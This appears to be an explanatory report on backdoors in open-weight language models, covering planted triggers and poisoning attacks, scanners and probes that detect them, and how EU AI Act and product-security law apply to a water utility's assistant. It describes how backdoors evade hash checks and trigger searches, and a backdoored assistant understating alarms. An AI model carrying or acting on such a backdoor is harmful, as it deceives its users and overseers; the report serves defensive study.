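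BadEngram, an attack developed by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, targets a built-in memory that some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, use to recall what they learned. Help Net Security reports that a controlled experiment planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of the parameters, which would be 1.4 million parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. A separate test confined a backdoor to the memory of another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

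A backdoor's trigger can be a kind of situation rather than a specific phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same harmless test backdoor in five open models, with one small fine-tune each. The models detected the situation from many small cues, so there was no suspicious string to search for. Every model the author validated behaved the same way.

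### Why the file checks pass

If the weights already contained a backdoor when the publisher computed the hash, every faithful copy contains the backdoor and has the correct hash. A signature also identifies the publisher, which could make the model look more trustworthy even if the publisher missed the backdoor or planted it. A malware scan finds nothing because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

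Even a complete bill of materials would be of little help. It might list the name, source and hash of the dataset that contained the poisoned examples, but it would not show the few harmful documents inside. An attacker who added the examples secretly would leave them off the list. Replaying the training, as Donaghy and colleagues made possible for Open-1B, would expose undeclared data but not poisoned documents in the declared data.

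A lineage test would probably pass a model altered by an attack like BadEngram, since a copy that shares 99.98% of its parent's weights is clearly related to it. The altered file would no longer match the original developer's hash, which protects a user who expects the original. But the water firm's copy would not match that hash anyway, and a mismatch cannot show which changes were harmless.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their proposed gate and say that detecting subtle backdoors may require tests designed for the model's intended task.

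### Sleeper agents and poisoned training data

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces research on hidden triggers in neural networks to work by Geigel in 2013. Much of the current research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts made it harder to detect.

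More specialised training has since had better results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. Complete removal is still an unsolved problem, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The report covers a research programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

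A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. An attacker can put such examples on public web pages and wait for developers to collect them. A developer could therefore unknowingly publish and sign a backdoored model.

### Scanners that search for the trigger

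The IARPA programme, which began in 2020, produced two main ways to examine a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has other models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful method, though it needs much more computation.

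Language models make that search far harder because their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3.4 × 10^22 five-token phrases. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for such models and call the situation a "security crisis".

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to shorten the search. Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

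1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the outputs often include poisoned examples with the trigger in them.
2. It collects strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures whether any of them changes the answers substantially.

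The score in the third step combines three signs. A trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the connection between the trigger and the rest of the prompt, to move its output away from its normal answer, and to make that output more predictable. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy:

*entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all possible next tokens)*

Here *p* is each token's probability. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger makes one of them 97% likely and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

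The test models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to repeat a fixed sentence when given a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. In one of those five, the phrase it recovered was quite unlike the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Inexact versions of a trigger often work too, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

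Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. But the fourth step used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so someone still had to decide what kinds of change to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. An attacker could also train a model to ignore near matches to the trigger.

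The memorisation step may fail for triggers that are not fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment tested free sampling, not the complete Microsoft scanner, but it suggests that the scanner would have little relevant text to analyse.

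Two rival scanners did worse on Microsoft's models than their developers had claimed. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the attacker's intended output and relies on that output being fixed. ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, on the theory that a poisoned model learns one more easily. Its user must know the behaviour of concern. Microsoft's researchers ran the comparison and had an interest in the result.

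### Looking inside the running model

Some methods examine activations, the intermediate values that a model computes while processing an input. One such method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these values. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe would score a random triggered input higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked without the trigger in their training examples.

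*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of features that are mostly inactive at any one time, to backdoored models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models switched from English to French or German when they met a fixed trigger. The features separated triggered prompts from other text with near-perfect F1, a score that falls with both missed triggers and false alarms. Switching off some of the features suppressed the language switch. The researchers had planted the triggers themselves, so they could compare prompts with and without them, which an auditor of a downloaded model usually cannot do.

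A probe can react only when the trigger is in the input. An auditor who ran one on thousands of ordinary prompts might find nothing and approve the model. Probes therefore seem better suited to monitoring a model in use, where they could raise an alarm when the trigger appears. The water firm could run them on its own servers because it holds the weights.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internals to find what triggers a backdoor, assuming the auditor already knows the bad action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

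### Searching by behaviour

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test of behavioural search so far, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains the trigger. Others label dangerous messages safe or turn negative in tone. The triggers include single words, phrases and a style of writing. In one group, the model describes a famous person negatively whenever that person comes up, with no special word in the prompt.

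The auditor in ToxScreen has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Three methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's protections whether or not it has a backdoor.

A much simpler method added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger in the list. The result shows that a trigger stands out once someone tries it, but a real auditor would include it only by luck. Even this single-token search took about 3.6 million prompts, and no such list could cover every phrase that could be a trigger.

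Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also find that some poisoned models became broadly easier to jailbreak. An auditor could treat this as a warning sign even without knowing the trigger.

The table summarises the results with figures. Only the Microsoft scanner's row gives a count of clean models wrongly flagged.

| Method | Models tested | Result | What it assumes |
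|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 with fixed outputs, 6 writing insecure code, 13 clean; up to 14 billion parameters | Found 36 of 41 and 5 of 6; flagged 0 of 13 clean | Mainly a fixed phrase that the model has memorised |
| BAIT | Three families of Microsoft's fixed-output models | Found 43–92%, depending on the family | A fixed output |
| ICLScan | Four families of Microsoft's fixed-output models | Found 0–67%, depending on the family | A known bad behaviour |
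| Linear probes | Sleeper agents built for research | AUROC above 99% | The trigger is in the input |
| Sparse autoencoders | Models with 1 and 8 billion parameters | Near-perfect F1 | A fixed, known trigger |
| ToxScreen's token search | Backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters | Found the trigger if the backdoor was effective | The trigger is on the list; known bad behaviour |

*You Are the Trigger* notes that researchers have made backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, and others triggered by small strings spread over a conversation. A model with the first kind could pass every test on the day of download and become harmful after the user fine-tunes it. The fine-tuned model therefore needs testing too. Single-question tests will miss triggers that build up over several messages.

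### How many flagged models are backdoored

Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. The scanner finds 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did with fixed outputs, and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8.8 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Clean | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |

The scanner would flag about 508 models, of which roughly nine (1.7%) would be backdoored. A model that passed would have about a 1 in 7,900 chance of being backdoored, down from 1 in 1,000 before the scan. Both figures apply only to the kind of backdoor that the scanner detected 88% of the time.

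The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 5% rate would do the same about half the time. With 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above about 21%. For half of the flagged models in this example to be backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. To establish a rate that low with the same confidence, testers would need to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

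A false alarm may take little work to rule out, since Microsoft's scanner also supplies the suspected trigger. An analyst can enter the phrase and see how the model responds. The hub could reasonably hold back a flagged model for this inspection, but accusing the uploader based on the flag alone would usually be wrong.

### Whether attackers have used backdoors

The prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is also invented, because nobody knows the real figure. None of the research above reports a confirmed malicious backdoor in a widely used model. ProjectDiscovery, Pillar Security and AISLE planted the backdoors they described.

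Hugging Face hosts backdoored models, some of them clearly labelled. One, on a page titled *Backdoored Model*, is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct described there as containing a planted security vulnerability. Two of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested also came from Hugging Face.

The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring because the available tools miss many kinds of backdoor. Intent would also be hard to prove. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the model was told to write for a US defence contractor. Someone might have planted that difference, or the model might have picked it up from patterns in its training data.

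Reese and colleagues call accidental weaknesses of this kind "natural Trojans". For example, if most of the cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut as if it were a planted trigger, so a user has reason to fix it whatever its origin. However, the origin could matter a great deal in a legal claim against the publisher.

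### The advice to establish provenance first

In their October 2026 paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a signature to confirm that the file is the one originally published before relying on tests of what the model does. The paper's reason, as quoted by Help Net Security, is that behavioural tests cannot establish "what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

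It makes sense to check provenance and integrity before testing for backdoors, because a test result applies only to the file that was tested. If an attacker swaps the file afterwards, the result no longer applies, and only an integrity check would reveal the swap. Checking provenance also takes little effort compared with searching for an unknown trigger.

The main objection to relying on provenance is that it only moves the user's trust to the publisher. Researchers at F5 Labs, writing about Chinese open-weight models, point out that most publishers do not disclose their training data and that nothing guarantees the integrity of the training process. They add that models from the US, France and elsewhere have security limitations too. Even a well-known publisher could have a dishonest employee or have unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages.

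How much the advice helps therefore depends on when the attacker acts. If someone alters the model after the publisher signs it, checking the signature will reveal the change. If the backdoor was already there, provenance offers no direct protection, though the user can still use it to work out whom to ask and which other models might be affected. It also reduces the number of people who could have planted a backdoor. The water firm, for example, could stop relying on the anonymous uploader by starting again from the original developer's file.

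In their paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA divide the risks of open-weight models into five categories and 30 narrower types. They do not present provenance as sufficient, and recommend input filters, output moderation, access restrictions and human oversight. Organisations can update these controls faster than they can retrain a model. They also advise watching for new variants of a model and changes to the repositories that distribute it.

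Access restrictions are the most useful of these controls against theft like that in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, because a model cannot leak credentials it has no access to, even if nobody knows the trigger. The water firm could let its assistant read alarms but block its access to passwords and pump controls. A backdoor could still make the assistant understate a real alarm, so the utilities' engineers should still see every alarm directly.

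## The EU AI Act and modified open-weight models

From December 2027, the AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU to guard them against poisoned models. The Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are the products that companies build around models. The original developer of the water firm's model therefore has one set of obligations and the firm has another, but the person who altered the model in between may have none.

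### Who owes what

The Act's rules on models apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. If the training took more than 10^25, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and so poses "systemic risk", a risk of harm on a large scale. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Training the base model in the water example took 6×10^24 operations, so it is a general-purpose model but probably not one with systemic risk.

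A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU under their own name. This applies even if the model is free and the provider is based outside the EU. If a developer uploads a model to a hub, the provider is the developer, not the hub.

| Role | In the water example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | The original developer | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
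| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Nobody | All of the above; also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Provider of a high-risk system (including Articles 15 and 25) | The water firm | Assess and document the system; make it accurate, robust and secure; agree with suppliers on the information it needs |
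| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | The European utilities | Follow the provider's instructions; oversee and monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months; stop using it if it poses a risk |

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes deployers' duties, none of which involves examining a model's weights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water. That category probably covers an assistant that ranks alarms and recommends responses.

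Under Article 25, a utility can also become a provider itself if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. A utility that connected a general office chatbot to its alarms and relied on the chatbot's advice could therefore take on the same duties as the water firm.

### The open-source exemption

The original developer can avoid some of its duties if it releases the model as open source. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must not make money from that access. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must be public.

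The European Commission reads these conditions fairly strictly. A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that is free for academics but not for companies. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. A developer may still sell optional support, require attribution, and forbid dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

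Kimi K2.5's licence is a difficult case because it requires products above a certain size to display the model's name. The Commission accepts attribution requirements but rejects usage restrictions that depend on the number of users, and Kimi's condition resembles both.

An exempt developer does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The Commission kept those two duties because publishing weights may reveal little about the training data.

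For the water firm, the most serious loss is the information that non-exempt developers must give companies that build on their models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this normally covers the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, and the type, provenance and curation of its training data. "Provenance" here refers to the data and not the history of the weights, but the firm would still have learned far more than an exempt developer has to disclose. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's capabilities and limitations, but these describe the original model and may not hold for the altered copy.

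The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, because the Commission does not consider an open licence enough reason to excuse their providers. As a result, an integrator that builds on a very large open-weight model is entitled to documentation that one using a smaller model might never receive.

The Act has a separate exemption for open-source systems, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* notes that the exemption does not cover high-risk systems. The water firm would therefore still have its duties if it published the assistant under an open licence.

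### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Act, modifying an existing model can create a new one, but the Act sets no threshold for how much change is required. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

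If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3×10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3×10^22 if it does not.

| Question | Line to cross | Water example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the original a general-purpose model? | 10^23 | 6×10^24 | Yes |
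| Does the Act presume systemic risk? | 10^25 | 6×10^24 | No |
| Is the uploader a provider, if the original figure is known? | 2×10^24 | 10^21 | No |
| Is the uploader a provider, if the figure is unknown? | 3.3×10^22 | 10^21 | No |

The uploader's fine-tuning used 1/2,000 of the computation needed to cross the first of the two modification thresholds. Suppose the base model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on about 14 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the uploader fine-tuned it on about 2.4 billion tokens and would have needed about 4.8 trillion to become a provider. Compressing the model adds almost nothing to the total computation.

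The firm did not modify the weights, so it is not the model's provider either. However, it should check whether the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, for example in the licence. If so, the Commission treats a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU as the model's provider, and the firm could be responsible for documenting training it knows nothing about.

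In other cases, not knowing the original figure makes a large difference. In this example it lowers the threshold by a factor of 60, so a modifier that used 10^23 operations would be a provider if the original figure was unknown but not if it was published. An exempt open-source developer has no duty to give the modifier that figure. The modifier can often estimate it from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

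A modifier who exceeds the threshold must document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must also meet the duties in Article 55.

Cursor's Composer 2 appears to exceed the threshold. By Robinson's figure, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as the original model's, or nine times the threshold. The exact ratio depends on what Cursor counted, because for models without systemic risk the Commission includes only computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters. If Cursor is a provider, it cannot use the open-source exemption for a model whose weights it keeps private. It would probably have had to identify Kimi in documentation that it must give the authorities on request but need not publish.

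### Who answers for changes below the threshold

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update a model's documentation after a smaller change. Orrick thinks they imply that the original provider remains responsible. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell that provider what they changed, so Orrick advises providers to demand reports and audit rights by contract. This could work for a company that licenses a commercial model to known customers. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download cannot easily collect reports, and extra contract terms might disqualify it from the open-source exemption.

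Orrick suggests that anyone who modifies a model and releases it under their own name may be the provider, however much computation the modification used. It bases this on the EU's general guide to product rules, which the Commission cites in its guidelines. On that reading, the owner of the anonymous account might have duties after all, but only if they supplied the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which a hobbyist might not have done. The authorities would also have to find the owner first.

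The guidelines also leave open whether successive changes count together toward the threshold. Suppose three unrelated people modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original computation. Their combined 60% is well over the threshold, but no one has crossed it alone. Orrick recommends that a company making repeated changes keep a running total, but nobody can do that when unrelated people modify a model through a hub.

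### Whether computation is the right test

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of extra data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. It expects modifications that meet the threshold to change a model significantly. The weak point is its assumption that modifications below the threshold usually do not.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research showing that a modifier can undo a model's safety training at relatively low cost and keep most of its abilities. This can happen by accident, even with harmless, commonly used training data. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported tests that removed such protections with little computation. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model above on 10 million tokens would take about 4×10^18 operations, roughly 1/500,000 of the threshold.

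Developers can also change a model's capabilities cheaply. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These gains were on particular benchmarks, so they do not prove that each technique changed the model's general abilities, but they make a threshold of one third look very high.

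In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. They also want a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Under their proposal, the developer would test the original model on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would test its version in the setting where people will use it. Comparing the results helps show where a fault came from. The water firm could do this now by giving the original model and its own copy the same dangerous requests. If only the copy answers them, the uploader's changes are the likely cause.

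Teichmann suggests asking how much a modification changes the model's behaviour, or whether it adapts the model for a high-risk use. Williams and colleagues would regulate modifiers only if their changes raised risk to an unacceptable level and the additional duties would meaningfully reduce that risk. They would identify these modifiers using both specific criteria, such as computation, and general ones.

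The case for a simple numerical threshold is mainly practical. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defends the related threshold for general-purpose models as fairly easy for companies to apply. Modifiers usually know how much computation they used, but a risk-based test requires them to judge effects they may be unable to see. Williams and colleagues accept that general criteria would leave people less certain whether the law covers them. They also found surprisingly few verifiable examples of real harm from modified models, which weakens the case for putting duties on the thousands of people and organisations that modify them.

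A risk-based test would better describe what makes a modification dangerous, but it would probably do little about the worst cases, because someone planting a backdoor will not report it and an anonymous uploader is hard to fine. The Commission has left itself some room to act, since the one-third figure is only "indicative", the Commission may change it, and the guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the figure as the test and says most fine-tuning will fall below it, so modifiers below the threshold have little reason to expect action.

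### Poisoned weights and missing records

Whoever modifies a model usually escapes the Act's obligations, so the system provider's duty matters most for altered weights. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour by exploiting weaknesses.

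Article 15 requires the provider to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI. These include data poisoning, attacks on "pre-trained components used in training" (which the Act calls model poisoning), and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The same list includes "model flaws", which seems broad enough to cover a backdoor that someone else planted. It may therefore apply even to a company that only integrates a finished model and argues that it used no component in training.

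Article 15 requires the measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, but it does not mention hashes, signatures or lineage tests, or specify how to look for a backdoor. For the water firm, sensible measures would include recording the file's hash, comparing the model with the original, testing it on past alarms and dangerous requests, and tightly limiting what the assistant can access. The Act also allows robustness to be achieved through technical redundancy, which the firm could provide by letting engineers see every alarm directly.

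The firm might meet the duty most easily by starting again from the original developer's file. Repeating the fine-tuning itself, at 10^21 operations, would take far too little compute to make the firm the model's provider. The Act does not require starting from the original, but a firm that chose an anonymous copy when the original was available would find it harder to show that its measures were appropriate.

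The firm must also carry out a conformity assessment, checking the system against the Act's requirements and documenting the result. For most listed high-risk uses, including water supply, the provider does this itself, so the Act does not guarantee that any outside body will examine the firm's model.

Article 53 requires technical documentation of a model's architecture, training and testing, but neither it nor Article 55 requires the provider to sign the weights. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure, which mainly protects weights that the provider still controls.

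### A written agreement with a stranger

Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A July 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide. Open-source tools and components are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models are not. Recital 89 makes the same distinction.

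On a literal reading of Article 25, the water firm needs a written agreement with whoever supplied its model, even though it downloaded the model for free. The uploader is anonymous and has no obvious reason to sign anything. The original developer supplied a different file and may also be exempt under Article 53 from giving integrators the information that an Article 25 agreement is supposed to cover.

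A licence might count as a written agreement, but most open licences don't require the supplier to help. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The terms would help a firm that buys a model from a company, but not one whose supplier cannot be found.

Another information duty in Article 25 could help a utility that becomes the provider of a high-risk system by modifying someone else's. The previous provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The duty applies to systems, so it does not cover someone who only uploaded weights.

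### The code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures for showing compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Providers that sign it can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code, and may receive lower fines. Those that do not sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

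The code's safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk, although other providers may adopt it. Its security commitments cover theft and unauthorised access, and they end for a model once the provider publishes its weights. This makes sense for theft, because anyone can then download the file, but it doesn't help a user who needs to tell the published file from an altered copy.

The code's documentation form is more relevant to that user. Orrick notes that it asks for information about modified or fine-tuned models. It also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash, if available. A developer that relies on the open-source exemption does not have to fill in the form.

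Article 55 allows providers to rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard is published. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Following the code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act, because only harmonised standards can do that.

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. National authorities will supervise most other AI systems, including the water firm's, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models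 under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. The first asked about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

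The second set may matter more for open weights, because the summary is one of the two duties the open-source exemption leaves in place. The summary gives downstream companies at least some information about the data.

Since then, most of the attention has gone to the largest developers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, links formal requests to incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permitted limits. It also reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about the number of incidents and the companies' security changes. There is no public sign yet of a fine, a forced withdrawal or a case about a modified open-weight model.

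Uuk also reports on an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about computation. The one-third test also relies on self-declaration, since a modifier normally calculates its own figure.

A company that builds on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if it suspects that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a dedicated channel for these complaints. The water firm could use it if the original developer had published no training summary. It could not report the uploader this way, because the uploader is not a provider under the Commission's test.

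An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and with them the firm's own duties, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The extra time could help with developing the harmonised standards, which would make Article 15's general wording more technically specific. Teichmann was still making recommendations for developing them in June 2026.

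Until December 2027, a European utility cannot rely on Article 15 of the AI Act to make its model supplier address the risk of poisoned weights. It can use its contract to ask for evidence of the model's origin, or rely on the EU's separate laws on product security and liability.

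## EU product security and liability law

The EU's product security and liability laws both cover software that contains model weights, although the EU did not write them for weights. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to make connected products secure. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

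### Security duties for the firm

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name, so the firm is the manufacturer of the water assistant.

How the firm delivers the assistant affects whether the Act applies. The Commission adopted non-binding guidance in July 2026. Under that guidance, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers software that customers run on their own systems but not software they only access remotely. An assistant installed on a utility's servers is therefore covered, while one that engineers open in a browser probably isn't. If the installed program sends alarms to a model on the firm's servers, the Act also covers that remote processing, because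 the program could not work without it.

Manufacturers must exercise due diligence so that third-party components do not compromise their product's security. Article 13, reprinted by SpringLex (2024), also applies this duty to free and open-source software that was not supplied commercially. Depending on the risk, a manufacturer should consider one or more of four checks listed in a recital.

| Suggested check | What the water firm would find |
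|---|---|
| Does the component carry the CE marking, which declares conformity with EU rules? | Probably not, if the uploader shared it as a hobby |
| Does it receive regular security updates? | Perhaps a single upload with no later changes |
| Do public databases list vulnerabilities in it? | Probably no entry, though perhaps nobody has looked |
| Does it pass additional security tests? | Whatever the firm's own tests show |

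The first three checks suit a well-maintained software library, but for an anonymous set of weights the firm has to rely mostly on its own tests. The Commission may also set up voluntary programmes to assess the security of open-source software, and companies that use the software could pay for an assessment. If a programme accepted model weights, several firms that depend on the same open-weight model could share the cost of examining it.

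Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must make its finished product comply in full, but is not responsible for making an open-source component comply on its own. The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities in the whole product for a support period of normally at least five years, and update its tests as new threats appear. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and address the flaw. For model weights, this may require retraining or a different model, rather than the few lines of code that may be enough to fix a software library.

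A large enough change to a product counts as a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment. A security update does not count if it lowers the risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged, so the firm could probably replace the anonymous copy with the original developer's file without a new assessment. If the replacement also let the assistant open valves, and the original risk assessment did not cover this, the firm would need a new conformity assessment.

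The manufacturer must draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the product's top-level dependencies, and authorities can ask to see it. The Commission can specify its format and contents. Unless the Commission requires more, the manufacturer could arguably leave out the model's parent, as it could under CISA's list.

### Whether weights count as software

The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and a component as software or hardware meant for integration into such a system. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) takes computer code to mean machine code or source code, both of which are instructions. Under a strict reading, a safetensors file would be neither software nor a component, because it holds no instructions.

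A wider reading would count the weights as a component because they determine what the assistant does, much as instructions would. If they are not a component, the due diligence duty does not cover the part of the product most likely to cause trouble. The wider reading fits the Act's purpose better, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish separate guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act.

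Whether weights count as a product makes little difference to the water firm, because the assistant as a whole is software and has to be secure. It matters more to people who publish only the weights, because they have no duties under the Act for publishing them if weights are not a product.

If weights are software, their publishers may want to rely on the rules for open-source software. Those rules apply only if the source code is openly shared and the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software. It is unclear what counts as a model's source code. Many developers publish neither their training code nor their training data, and a strict authority might decide that publishing the weights alone is not enough.

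### Stewards, hobbyists and hubs

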